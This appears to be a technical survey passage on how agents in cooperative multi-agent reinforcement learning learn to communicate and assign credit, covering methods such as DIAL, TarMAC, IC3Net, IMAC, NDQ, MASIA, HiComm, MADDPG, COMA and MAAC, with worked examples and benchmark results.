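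DIAL requires access to every agent's network during training, and Eccles and colleagues object that this treats the team as a single entity. They kept the learners separate and added two training losses. Positive signalling rewards a sender whose messages vary overall but are fairly predictable in any given situation. Positive listening rewards a receiver whose action probabilities change when the messages are removed. In the coin game, each loss pushes $a$ or $b$ away from zero without the other agent having to change first.

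They tested the losses on a game in which the sender sees a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 symbols, and the receiver must name the sum of that digit and its own. Without communication, the best average reward is 0.1. With reward learning alone, none of 50 runs scored above 0.2. Adding positive listening raised the share of runs above 0.2 to 88%, and adding positive signalling raised it to 98%. With both losses, all 50 runs passed 0.2, and the average reward was 0.98. Earlier work had proposed an extra reward for influencing the receiver, but this produced no successful runs, since a sender can influence a receiver with messages unrelated to what it sees.

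A longer task called Treasure Hunt gave a more modest result. One agent can see treasure at the bottom of tunnels but can't reach it, and the other can reach it but must search for it. The best of 50 runs without communication scored 13. Agents trained on reward alone beat that score in 28% of runs, and agents trained with both losses beat it in 94%. The average reward rose from 12.5 to 15.1. Many teams still learned a poor code, in which the sender reported on only one of the four tunnels.

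### Basing messages on observations

*Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (Lin, Huh and colleagues, 2021) uses reward to train only the receiver's actions, not the sender's messages. Each agent instead trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it from the compressed version. The input is features of the agent's own observation, and the agent broadcasts the compressed version, a discrete vector of length 10. Agents share neither weights nor gradients, so training can be fully decentralized, although messages still pass between agents at execution.

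The comparison covers three tasks. In the CIFAR game, two agents must name the type of object in each other's picture. In RedBlueDoors, two agents must open a red door before a blue one. In FindGoal, three agents search a maze for a goal. Each figure is an average over ten training runs.

| Messages | CIFAR game (reward) | RedBlueDoors (reward) | FindGoal (steps, fewer is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
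| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 169 |
| Learned from reward | 0.10 | 0.17 | 185 |
| Learned from reward, with the losses from Eccles and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.73 | 158 |
| Autoencoder | 0.35 | 0.98 | 104 |

Agents that learned their messages from reward did hardly better than agents that didn't communicate, and on FindGoal their average was slightly worse. Autoencoder messages gave the best results on every task, matching or beating agents that sent their complete, uncompressed internal vectors. An explanation consistent with the coin game is that reconstruction makes the messages depend on the observation from early in training, so the receiver has something to learn from.

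The gains from messages are harder to interpret in RedBlueDoors than in the CIFAR game. In the CIFAR game an agent can't know its partner's picture without a message, so a team without messages can expect to score about 0.1 at most. In RedBlueDoors one agent could open both doors by itself, so the baseline's score of 0.12 reflects poor learning. The autoencoder's advantage there comes partly from help with a search that a better trained team without messages might also manage.

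Lin and colleagues then tried to improve the autoencoder's messages by training an additional message policy on reward. Performance fell in two tasks and stayed about the same in FindGoal. Longer training and alternating between the two objectives did not help. One weakness of the autoencoder is that its messages describe whatever the agent sees, whether or not it matters to the team. In the coloured-digit game, its training would not favour sending odd or even over red or green. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023) also bases messages on the shared environment, but replaces reconstruction with an objective that trains agents in similar states to send similar messages.

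### Discrete messages and the Gumbel-softmax

Real networks transmit bits, and discrete symbols are also easier for people to inspect. But choosing one symbol from a list provides no useful gradient, because a small change in the sender's weights usually leaves the chosen symbol unchanged. DIAL's noisy channel and the Gumbel-softmax are two ways around this, and *Emergent Quantized Communication* (2022) called the Gumbel-softmax the default method.

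Suppose the sender gives symbols A and B probabilities $p = 0.7$ and $0.3$. One can draw a symbol at random by adding a noise value $g_k$ from a Gumbel distribution to each $\log p_k$ and taking the larger sum. The Gumbel-softmax replaces the choice of the larger sum with a smooth function:

$$\tilde{w}_k = \frac{\exp((\log p_k + g_k)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau)}$$

If the noise values are 0.1 and 0.5, the sums are −0.26 for A and −0.70 for B, so A is drawn because its sum is larger. The smooth version is a blend of 0.61 A and 0.39 B at temperature $\tau = 1$, and of 0.99 A and 0.01 B at $\tau = 0.1$. Gradients can flow through the blend back to the sender. A lower temperature makes the blend closer to the actual draw, but the gradients are then mostly close to zero.

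A receiver that trains on blends of symbols may misread real symbols later. In the game in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017), a sender describes an image with a string of symbols, and the receiver must pick it out from 127 others. Training on blends reduced success at test time by up to 20%. To fix this, they used the straight-through version, which sends the actual symbol forward and uses the gradient of the blend on the way back. Learning from reward usually took about five times as many updates as the straight-through method, and was slightly better only when the sender could use only one symbol. The straight-through gradient is biased, but after 400 updates it pointed in broadly the right direction more than 99% of the time.

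*An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues, 2022) compares five ways of making messages discrete within DIAL, four of which are in the table. In the number task, five agents each receive a number from 0 to 255 and must say whether all the numbers are the same. In the navigation task, one agent guides another to a landmark. In the last task, ten agents compare single bits over a channel that flips a bit of a message half the time.

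| Method | Numbers (maximum 5) | Navigation (higher is better) | Faulty channel (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL's noisy channel | 4.60 | −22.3 | 9.90 |
| Plain rounding, with gradients passed back unchanged | 4.97 | −32.2 | 5.14 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 4.59 | −21.5 | 9.89 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 4.76 | −24.2 | 9.84 |

Plain rounding learned fastest on the number task but scored no better than guessing on the faulty channel, where the other methods found codes that still work when a bit is flipped. Vanneste and colleagues attribute this robustness to the noise that those methods add in training. No method was best in every test, and they recommend DIAL's channel or a straight-through method as a default.

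### What has replaced these designs

By 2025 and 2026, few researchers proposed using RIAL, DIAL or CommNet unmodified, although CommNet remains a common baseline. One reason, according to a survey by Chen and colleagues, is that codes learned purely for reward tend to be hard to interpret and to fail when the task or team changes. Attention over messages has largely replaced plain averaging, and researchers increasingly specify what messages should contain.

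*M2I2* (2025) trains agents to reconstruct the state and infer teammates' intentions from messages. It quickly reached a 100% win rate in Hallway, where many other methods failed, though agents can solve Hallway without messages at execution. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill and Koh, 2025) compared messages that agents learned end to end with messages summarizing each agent's simulated future path. The learned messages worked in simple grid worlds, but the path summaries did better as the tasks became harder.

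In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026), a large language model reads a description of the task and writes a program that turns observations into messages, so the messages are not learned by gradient descent. A separate network then tests how well each agent can reconstruct the full state from the messages, and the language model revises the program twice, first to add missing information and then to even out what different agents know. The agents train with QMIX and use the finished program at execution, without calling the language model again. On a StarCraft II task in which only one unit can see the enemy, this gave the team a more accurate estimate of the enemy's position than sharing every observation did, because the raw observations contained so much redundant information. The method also outperformed earlier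 learned-message methods across several benchmarks.

Teams of language models usually communicate in text, which gives them a shared code from the start. Some recent systems instead exchange continuous vectors, as CommNet did. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) passes one model's final hidden states to another through a small trained adapter, in sequence and without averaging them. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) gave each of two models one of the two facts needed to answer a question. With four hidden vectors as the message, accuracy was 80.8%. It fell to 46.8% when the vectors came from a different question. A wrong message can also mislead the receiver, so the 34-point drop may overstate the gain over sending nothing.

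## How do agents learn whom to listen to and when to stay silent?

CommNet averages messages with equal weight, so irrelevant messages can obscure a useful one. Later methods let receivers weight messages by relevance, or let senders shorten or withhold them.

Pynadath and Tambe proved that a cooperative team loses nothing by sending everything when messages carry no penalty. Being selective can therefore help only if messages carry a penalty or are unreliable, or if too much input makes learning harder. *Efficient Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that too much input can make learning harder. In one experiment, cars in Traffic Junction were trained with QMIX, without messages, and with different ranges of sight. Cars that saw one cell around them learned better policies than cars that saw either nothing or the whole map. Seeing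 more cannot lower the best achievable return, because a car can ignore what it sees, so the cars with full sight must have learned less well.

### Attention

Attention is a weighted average whose weights depend on the content of the messages. Each sender produces a value, the vector that carries the content, and a key, a vector that describes what the message is about. Each receiver produces a query, a vector that describes what it needs. The score of a message is the dot product of query and key: multiply their matching entries and add up the results. Most methods also divide by the square root of the key's length, which keeps the scores from growing with it. The softmax function then turns the scores $s_1, s_2, \dots$ into positive weights that add up to 1, and the receiver takes the weighted sum of the values:

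$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(s_j)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k)}, \qquad c = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

Suppose a receiver's query gives three teammates scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the teammates' values are 1, −1 and 0, the receiver gets 0.665 − 0.245 = 0.42, whereas a plain average would give 0. Each additional point multiplies a message's weight relative to the others by about 2.7. If the first teammate's score were 5 instead of 2, it would get 97.6% of the weight.

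Every step of the attention calculation is differentiable, so backpropagation can train the networks that produce queries, keys and values, and nobody has to label which messages matter. Some centralized critics use the same calculation to weight information about different agents during training.

### TarMAC

*TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2018) applied attention to messages between agents. At each step an agent broadcasts a key of 16 numbers and a value of 32, and its teammates receive them one step later. Each receiver computes a query from its own memory and sums the values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. It also attends to its own message, which is useful for an agent that has reached its goal and only needs to stay there. A central critic guides training, but agents still need the messages at execution.

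A sender's key can describe the kind of agent the message is for, such as cars heading east, but it never names a recipient, so the method still works when agents join or leave. In a test called SHAPES, four agents search a large image for shapes of given colours, and each sees only a 5 × 5 patch. When one agent passed something blue, the teammate looking for blue began to attend to that agent's messages and then moved to the same place. Das and colleagues suggest that the key encoded the colour and the value encoded the location.

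The table gives success rates averaged over five training runs. House3D is a simulated home in which four agents must find a fireplace using first-person images.

| Task | No messages | Averaged messages | TarMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPES, all four agents seek red | 83.6% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| SHAPES, agents seek different colours | 69.1% | 82.4% | 85.8% |
| Traffic Junction, one junction | 84.9% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
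| Traffic Junction, four junctions | 74.1% | 78.9% | 84.6% |
| House3D | 62.1% | 64.3% | 68.9% |

In SHAPES, most of the gain came from having messages at all. Attention added nothing when all four agents were looking for red, presumably because a sighting was then useful to all of them. It added 3.4 points when the agents had different goals, but the uncertainty in that comparison is about as large. The clearest improvement came from a second round of messages before each action, which raised success on four junctions from 84.6% to 97.1%. A third round brought no further gain. Message length mattered much less, since cars that sent a single number did almost as well as cars that sent 64.

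Attention does not reduce traffic on the channel. A softmax weight is never exactly 0, and a receiver needs a message's key before it can decide that the message is irrelevant. In TarMAC, agents send each value along with its key, so an ignored message uses as much bandwidth as an important one.

### Learning when to speak

Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, gave CommNet's agents a switch. Their method, IC3Net, has a small network that reads an agent's memory $h_j$ and outputs $g_j = 1$ to send or $g_j = 0$ to stay silent. Agent $j$ then receives

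$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\, C \sum_{j' \ne j} g_{j'} h_{j'}$$

where $J$ is the number of active agents and $C$ is a learned matrix. Silent agents still count in $J-1$, so a lone warning is diluted as much as in CommNet, but nothing now obscures it. Because the switch is a yes-or-no choice, IC3Net trains it by trial and error, raising the probability of choices that high returns follow.

IC3Net also trains each agent on its own reward instead of the team's average, so a car in Traffic Junction learns from its own delays and collisions. This eases credit assignment but departs from the Dec-POMDP's single shared reward. Singh and colleagues made the task harder by limiting each car's view to its own position. The table shows the share of successful episodes.

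| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages, individual rewards | 29.8% | 3.4% | 35.0% |
| No messages, shared reward | 30.2% | 3.4% | 47.0% |
| CommNet (shared reward) | 93.0% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| IC3Net (individual rewards) | 93.0% | 89.3% | 72.4% |

These results are not evidence that the switch helps, because Singh and colleagues held it open throughout this test. They attribute IC3Net's advantage over CommNet to individual rewards. Such rewards helped only agents that could communicate. Without messages, they lowered success on the hard version from 47% to 35%.

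Singh and colleagues tested the switch in a game where predators search a grid for a stationary prey. The prey was also a learning agent. It earned reward until a predator found it, and sending messages could give away its position, so it learned to stay silent. When the predators' rewards rose with the number of predators at the prey, they kept the switch open almost all the time. When they had to split a reward, they rarely communicated, and did so mainly before reaching the prey. Singh and colleagues suggest fixing the switch open in cooperative tasks, since agents then train faster. This agrees with Pynadath and Tambe's result, because nothing in the cooperative game penalized sending messages.

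Other designs limit who communicates. *Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Jiang and Lu, 2018) introduces ATOC, in which each agent judges from its own observation and intended action whether to open a communication group with nearby agents. Agents learn this from the critic's estimate of how much the group's joint actions improve on independent ones. *Learning to Schedule Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2019) introduces SchedNet, in which agents compute priorities from their own observations and the few with the highest priority use a shared radio channel. SchedNet beat alternatives such as no communication and taking turns by 32% to 43%. *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Ding, Huang and Lu, 2020) introduces I2C, in which an agent learns to request messages only from visible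 teammates whose actions would change its own choice. A central critic measures this influence during training.

Ding and colleagues tested I2C on a task in which seven agents must cover seven landmarks without colliding. I2C agents covered 6.1 landmarks on average, and agents that always asked every visible teammate covered 4.7. MADDPG, which uses no messages at execution, covered 4.3, while TarMAC and IC3Net covered fewer than one. They suspect that TarMAC and IC3Net struggle when a team reward does not split into individual rewards. The learning algorithm may also matter, because I2C builds on MADDPG and the other two do not. The comparison between I2C and asking everyone is more informative because the two teams differ only in whom they ask.

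### Limiting what a message contains

A switch limits how many messages agents send, but one long message can still fill the channel. *Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) uses the channel's capacity to limit the messages' entropy, which is roughly the average number of bits they need when common messages get short codes. A noiseless channel with a bandwidth of $B$ hertz and $K$ signal levels carries at most $2B\log_2 K$ bits per second. With 1,000 hertz and four levels, that is 4,000 bits per second, so if a team sends 100 messages per second, they can average at most 40 bits each.

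Their method, IMAC, uses an information bottleneck. Agent $i$ maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[Q_i] - \beta\, I(H_i; M_i)$$

Here $H_i$ is everything the agent takes as input at that step (its observation and the messages it has received), $M_i$ is the message it sends, and $I$ is their mutual information, the number of bits that the message reveals about the input. Each bit lowers the objective by $\beta$. Suppose agent 1 sees the roll of a four-sided die and agent 2 gets a reward of 1 for correctly saying whether the result is odd or even. A message that names the face reveals 2 bits, and one that gives only odd or even reveals 1 bit, but both lead to a return of 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the objective is 0.8 for the first message and 0.9 for the second. If $\beta$ exceeds 0.5, it is better for agent 1 to stay silent and agent 2 to guess, which gives an average return of 0.5.

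Computing $I$ exactly requires knowing the distribution of messages over all possible inputs. IMAC instead penalizes the distance between each message's distribution and a fixed bell curve, which gives an upper bound on $I$. Designers can choose a narrower or wider curve to suit the bandwidth.

NDQ, from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization*, goes further and rewards messages for being informative about the receiver's action. Its agents learn with QMIX and act on their own most of the time. For a sender $i$, the objective adds up over all receivers $j$:

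$$\sum_j \Big[ I(A_j; M_{ij} \mid T_j, M_{(-i)j}) - \beta H(M_{ij}) \Big]$$

The first term measures how much information the message $M_{ij}$ adds about the receiver's action $A_j$, beyond the receiver's own history $T_j$ and the other agents' messages $M_{(-i)j}$. The second term, the entropy $H$, penalizes long messages. In practice, NDQ draws each entry of a message from a normal distribution with variance 1 and penalizes its mean $\mu$ by $\beta\mu^2/2$. This pushes unhelpful entries toward 0, and senders leave out those below a threshold. On StarCraft II tasks, agents could drop more than 80% of their communication without performing worse.

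A message can be informative without raising the return, because bits do not measure reward. Suppose one message tells a car which of two equally likely lanes is slightly faster, and taking the faster lane adds 0.02 to the reward. The message carries 1 bit per step and adds 0.01 on average, because a car that guesses is right half the time. Another message warns of a collision that would otherwise happen in one step out of a hundred and reduce the reward by 10. It carries only about 0.08 bits per step but adds 0.1 on average. An objective that counts bits scores the lane message about twelve times higher, although the warning adds ten times as much reward. NDQ partly corrects for this by also training its messages on the Q-learning error, which depends on reward.

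Compression can also remove information the team needs. Guan and colleagues tested several methods on recorded play from Hallway, a task introduced with NDQ in which agents must reach a goal at the same moment. A team that broadcast everything succeeded in 88% to 100% of episodes, depending on the set of recordings, and NDQ in 11% to 99.5%. NDQ did worse on all five sets, though by only 0.1 percentage points on one.

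### Reconstructing the state from every message

Guan and colleagues' method, MASIA, changes only how receivers process messages. Every agent broadcasts its observation. Each receiver then computes a query, key and value for every message and uses self-attention to compare each message with all the others. A further network merges the results into a single vector $z$ that does not depend on the order of the messages.

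Reward alone gives $z$ only a weak learning signal, so MASIA adds two training losses. In one, a decoder $g$ tries to reconstruct the full state $s$ from $z$, with the error

$$\lVert g(z) - s \rVert^2$$

In the other, a network predicts $z$ a few steps ahead from the current $z$ and the team's actions. At execution, the agents need the messages but not the state or the decoder. Lin and colleagues' autoencoder applies the same idea to the sender.

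Most agents need only part of the state, so each MASIA agent multiplies each entry of $z$ by a separate weight between 0 and 1. In Traffic Junction, two cars in similar positions away from the junction had nearly the same weights. In Hallway, agents learned more slowly without the added losses, and some runs without either loss failed to solve the harder version in two million steps.

MASIA matched or beat the other methods on every task Guan and colleagues tried, including Hallway and two StarCraft II battles in which one unit scouts for the rest. In Level-Based Foraging, where agents cooperate to collect food on a grid, QMIX without messages did as well as MASIA. The same game gives more evidence that extra messages can hurt learning. Guan and colleagues also trained teams on ten sets of recorded foraging games. On every set, the team that broadcast everything scored 1 to 8 points lower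 than the same learner without messages, though individual scores varied widely between runs. MASIA scored 4 to 11 points higher than the learner without messages.

### Communication over a graph

Real agents often can't reach the whole team. Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge (2026), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication*, compare twelve recent methods that treat the team as a graph, with agents as nodes and communication links as edges. In a graph neural network, each node repeatedly combines its own vector with those of its neighbours:

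$$h_i^{(l)} = \psi\Big(h_i^{(l-1)},\ \bigoplus_{j \in N(i)} \phi\big(h_i^{(l-1)}, h_j^{(l-1)}\big)\Big)$$

The function $\phi$ builds the message from neighbour $j$, the operator $\bigoplus$ combines the messages by a sum, average or maximum, and $\psi$ updates the node's vector. CommNet fits this form if every agent has a link to every other and $\bigoplus$ is an average. With attention, $\phi$ also multiplies each message by a weight.

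Each layer carries information one link further. If four drones fly in a line and can reach only their immediate neighbours, the first learns about the second after one layer and about the fourth after three. Agents can therefore learn about others beyond their radio range, but each layer requires another exchange before they act. If the channel allows only one exchange per time step, information from the fourth drone arrives at least two steps later than information from the second, which can lower the best achievable return.

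Some methods instead route all messages through a central node, which Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues call a proxy. They consider this harmless in training, but at execution it requires a perfect connection between the proxy and every agent. That may be realistic in a warehouse but is much less realistic for a fleet of drones.

### Asking for a particular fact

In most of these methods, the sender decides what a message contains. *HiComm* (Zhao, Jha and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the receiver request information. It applies to tasks in which observations fall into groups of similar things, such as the computers on one part of a network. A receiver turns its observation into a query, then picks a group to ask about and a teammate to ask. The teammate finds the best match for the query among the items it can see in that group and returns that item's unprocessed description. These choices are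 discrete, so HiComm trains them with the straight-through Gumbel-softmax. An additional loss steers requests toward information that the teammate has and the receiver lacks, and its influence fades as the agents come to have the same information.

The table compares HiComm with two other learned methods, CACOM and T2MAC, using MAPPO. In the cyber-attack task, six agents try to take over a computer network that trained agents defend. The StarCraft II figures are for five-unit battles in SMACv2 with Protoss units. Each cell gives the team's reward and, in brackets, the kilobytes each agent receives per episode.

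| Method | Cyber attack | StarCraft II | Football |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 990 (0) | 14.8 (0) | 0.79 (0) |
| CACOM | 1,692 (37) | 16.0 (47) | 0.83 (21) |
| T2MAC | 1,554 (134) | 15.6 (169) | 0.85 (137) |
| HiComm | 1,941 (8) | 16.7 (11) | 0.86 (14) |
| Everyone's full observation | 2,110 (8,421) | 17.4 (244) | 0.89 (382) |

HiComm achieved the highest reward of the three learned methods and sent the least data. In the cyber-attack task, it recovered 85% of the gap between no messages and full sharing with about a thousandth of the data. Part of that gap reflects poor learning in the no-communication baseline. When Zhao and colleagues trained the same agents with separate critics instead of MAPPO's central one, the team without messages scored 1,436 instead of 990, so almost half of HiComm's 951-point gain over the 990 baseline did not require messages at execution. With separate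 critics, T2MAC outperformed HiComm, scoring 1,623 to HiComm's 1,527.

### Lossy and late messages

Most learned methods assume that every message arrives complete. But robots that lose line of sight may have to queue their data until the connection returns, and a brief connection may carry only part of it. *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth*, from September 2026, adapts IMAC to messages that the channel cuts short. IMAC produces all the entries of a message at once, in no particular order, so the part that gets through may lack what the receiver needs. The newer method generates the entries one after another and is trained so that every opening portion of the message is useful on its own.

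In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026) shorten messages with the discrete cosine transform, a standard tool for compressing signals. It rewrites a list of numbers as a weighted sum of cosine waves, from slow to fast, and the sender can transmit only the weights, or coefficients, of the slow waves. If an agent sends the first two of the four coefficients for the message (1, 2, 3, 4), the receiver recovers about (1.04, 1.90, 3.10, 3.96). The same compression distorts the message (1, −1, 1, −1) much more, to about (0.50, 0.21, −0.21, −0.50). Pina and colleagues' agents combine messages by attention, and an added loss trains the messages to help predict each agent's next observation. These agents kept performing well under heavy compression. The added loss, like other measures of information, does not depend on reward.

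Delay can be built into the design, as in TarMAC, where every message arrives one step late. Longer or irregular delays need other methods. Zhao and colleagues point to CoDe, which accounts for teammates' intentions and the age of their messages.

### Teams of language models

The same ideas are now used to decide who talks to whom in teams of language models. In *Learning Who Talks to Whom*, Li, Yu and colleagues (October 2026) trained a small scheduling network for three language-model agents with different roles, without changing the language models themselves. In each round, the scheduler has each agent work alone, switch off, or send to or receive from either all its teammates or only those selected by attention. It learns through value decomposition, with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for the tokens (pieces of text) that the models process. With GPT-OSS-120B as the language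 model, average accuracy over nine benchmarks was 75.0%, against 57.8% for one model working alone and 71.8% for Agent Q-Mix, an earlier learned scheduler that used 18% more tokens. The gain over the single model depended heavily on the task. Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 46.7% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, but only from 42.4% to 43.2%, or about two questions, on 250 very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the scheduler switched agents off in 21% of its decisions on the exam but in only 4% on HotpotQA.

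## How does a critic that attends to every agent work?

In TarMAC and similar methods, the policies use attention, so agents need their teammates' messages whenever they act. The critic can use attention instead, combining all agents' observations and actions to estimate the return. A teammate's observations then affect an actor only through updates to the actor's weights.

### MADDPG: a critic for each agent

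Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, introduced MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient). Each agent $i$ has an actor that takes in only its own observation $o_i$, and a critic $Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ that takes in the actions of all $N$ agents. The input $x$ is usually the list of all their observations. Separate critics allow agents to have different rewards, so the method also works for competing agents. The gradient for an actor's weights $\theta_i$ is

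$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)\, Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)\big]$$

The term $\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i$ is the change in weights that makes action $a_i$ more likely, and the critic's value determines how large that change is. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, MADDPG uses an actor $\mu_i(o_i)$ that outputs one definite action:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta_i} \mu_i(o_i)\, \nabla_{a_i} Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)\big|_{a_i = \mu_i(o_i)}\big]$$

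If the critic's estimate rises as the steering angle increases, the update makes the actor choose a larger angle. The gradient runs from the critic through the action into the actor, much as DIAL's gradient runs through a message.

The critic learns by minimizing the squared difference between its estimate and $r_i + \gamma Q_i'(x', a_1', \dots, a_N')$, where the next actions come from slowly updated copies of all the actors. Training therefore requires every agent's policy. Lowe and colleagues also had each agent learn approximate models of the others' policies, which worked as well as the true policies on a communication task.

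The button game shows why it helps to know the other agents' actions. If agent 2 goes from pressing A 20% of the time to 80%, agent 1's average reward for pressing A rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and its earlier experience becomes misleading. A critic that takes in both actions only has to learn that matching earns 1 and not matching earns 0, which stays true whatever agent 2 learns. In general, for any policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$,

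$$P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_N) = P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$$

The learning problem is stationary in this sense, so MADDPG can train on stored experience. But in tasks with many steps, the value of a joint action also depends on what the agents do afterwards, so the critic's target still changes as the policies do. The equation also assumes that the critic has the state, but the agents' combined observations may not reveal all of it.

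A central critic also makes the gradients less noisy. Lowe and colleagues consider $N$ agents that press buttons at random and earn 1 only if all of them press one particular button. A gradient estimate from one attempt points in the right direction with probability $0.5^N$, or about one in a thousand for ten agents. The critic removes the variation from not knowing the teammates' actions, but it does not make the successful joint action more frequent.

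In one test, a speaker sees which of three landmarks is the target, and a listener must go there. The listener reached the target in 84.0% of episodes with MADDPG and in 32.0% with DDPG, the single-agent algorithm that MADDPG extends. With four other methods that lack a central critic, it reached the target in 14% to 25%. Listeners trained without a central critic learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks. The critic helped the MADDPG pair learn a code, but the listener still needs the speaker's symbol at execution.

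The gains were smaller where agents had to spread out over landmarks without colliding. With three agents, MADDPG had 0.21 collisions per episode and DDPG had 0.38. With six agents, MADDPG had 1.37 and DDPG had 1.59, and the average distance to the landmarks was almost identical. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) notes that MADDPG is no longer widely used, although many later methods adopted its central critic.

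### COMA: comparing an action with the alternatives

An estimate of the team's return does not show which agent earned it. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, addressed this with COMA, a method for teams with a shared reward. One critic estimates $Q(s, a)$ for the state and the joint action, and each agent learns from its own advantage:

$$A_i(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q(s, (a_{-i}, a_i'))$$

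Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions the teammates took. The sum is the counterfactual baseline, the average value over every action agent $i$ could have taken while its teammates' actions stay fixed.

Suppose an agent's two actions are equally likely and have values 10 and 4, given what its teammates did. The baseline is 7, so the advantages are +3 and −3. If the teammates' actions had added 20 to both values, the baseline would be 27 and the advantages would still be +3 and −3, so the agent gets no credit for its teammates' success. Once the agent chooses the better action 90% of the time, the baseline is 9.4 and that action's advantage is only 0.6. Foerster and colleagues link COMA's stable training to its updates shrinking as a policy settles.

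Subtracting the baseline does not bias learning. The baseline $b$ does not depend on the agent's own action, so its expected contribution to the gradient is

$$b \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i)\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i) = b\, \nabla \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

Earlier methods compared the team's reward with the reward it would have earned if the agent had taken some default action. That required extra simulations and a sensible choice of default. COMA gets the comparison from its critic, which takes the teammates' actions as input and outputs one value for each of the agent's own actions. For five agents with ten actions each, the critic has 10 outputs instead of the 100,000 it would have with one per joint action, and one pass through the network gives all the action values used in the baseline.

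On four small StarCraft battles, Foerster and colleagues compared COMA with a method that had the same kind of central critic but used the ordinary state value as its baseline. COMA's win rate was 4 to 10 percentage points higher in each battle. Zhao and Xie (2025), in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, later ran COMA on eleven SMAC and SMACv2 tasks, and it never won more than 7% of battles. MAPPO, which averages over all agents' actions in its baseline, won between 40% and 99.5%. One suggested explanation is relative overgeneralization, in which agents settle for actions that do tolerably well whatever their teammates do, instead of better actions that need cooperation.

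### MAAC: attention inside the critic

MADDPG's critics join all observations and actions into one long input, and much of it may be irrelevant to a given agent. Iqbal and Sha (2019), in *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this with attention. In their method, MAAC, a small network $g_i$ turns each agent's observation and action into a vector $e_i = g_i(o_i, a_i)$. The critic's estimate for agent $i$ is then

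$$Q_i(o, a) = f_i(e_i, x_i), \qquad x_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \alpha_{ij}\, \sigma(V e_j), \qquad \alpha_{ij} \propto \exp\big((W_k e_j)^\top W_q e_i\big)$$

The matrices $W_q$, $W_k$ and $V$ produce the queries, keys and values, $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, and $f_i$ is a two-layer network. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1 over the other agents. MAAC runs four of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and joins their results. Each head can therefore focus on different agents.

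All agents use the same $W_q$, $W_k$ and $V$, and the critics train together on one regression loss:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\big[(Q_i(o, a) - y_i)^2\big], \qquad y_i = r_i + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\bar{Q}_i(o', a') - \eta \log \bar{\pi}_i(a_i' \mid o_i')\big]$$

The bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks. The term with $\eta$ rewards randomness in the policy and comes from soft actor-critic (SAC), the single-agent algorithm on which MAAC builds. Estimating one agent's return is similar to estimating another's, so training on the errors in either estimate can improve the shared matrices, even when the agents have different rewards.

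MAAC uses the same kind of baseline as COMA. To compute it in one pass, the critic leaves agent $i$'s action out of that agent's encoding, includes the teammates' actions in theirs, and outputs a value for each action agent $i$ could take. In the earlier example, the outputs would be 10 and 4, and weighting them by the policy's probabilities gives 7. Unlike COMA, MAAC allows agents to have different sets of actions and individual rewards. It also samples every agent's action from the current policies when it updates an actor, whereas MADDPG takes the teammates' actions from stored experience, which can train an agent to coordinate with policies its teammates no longer follow.

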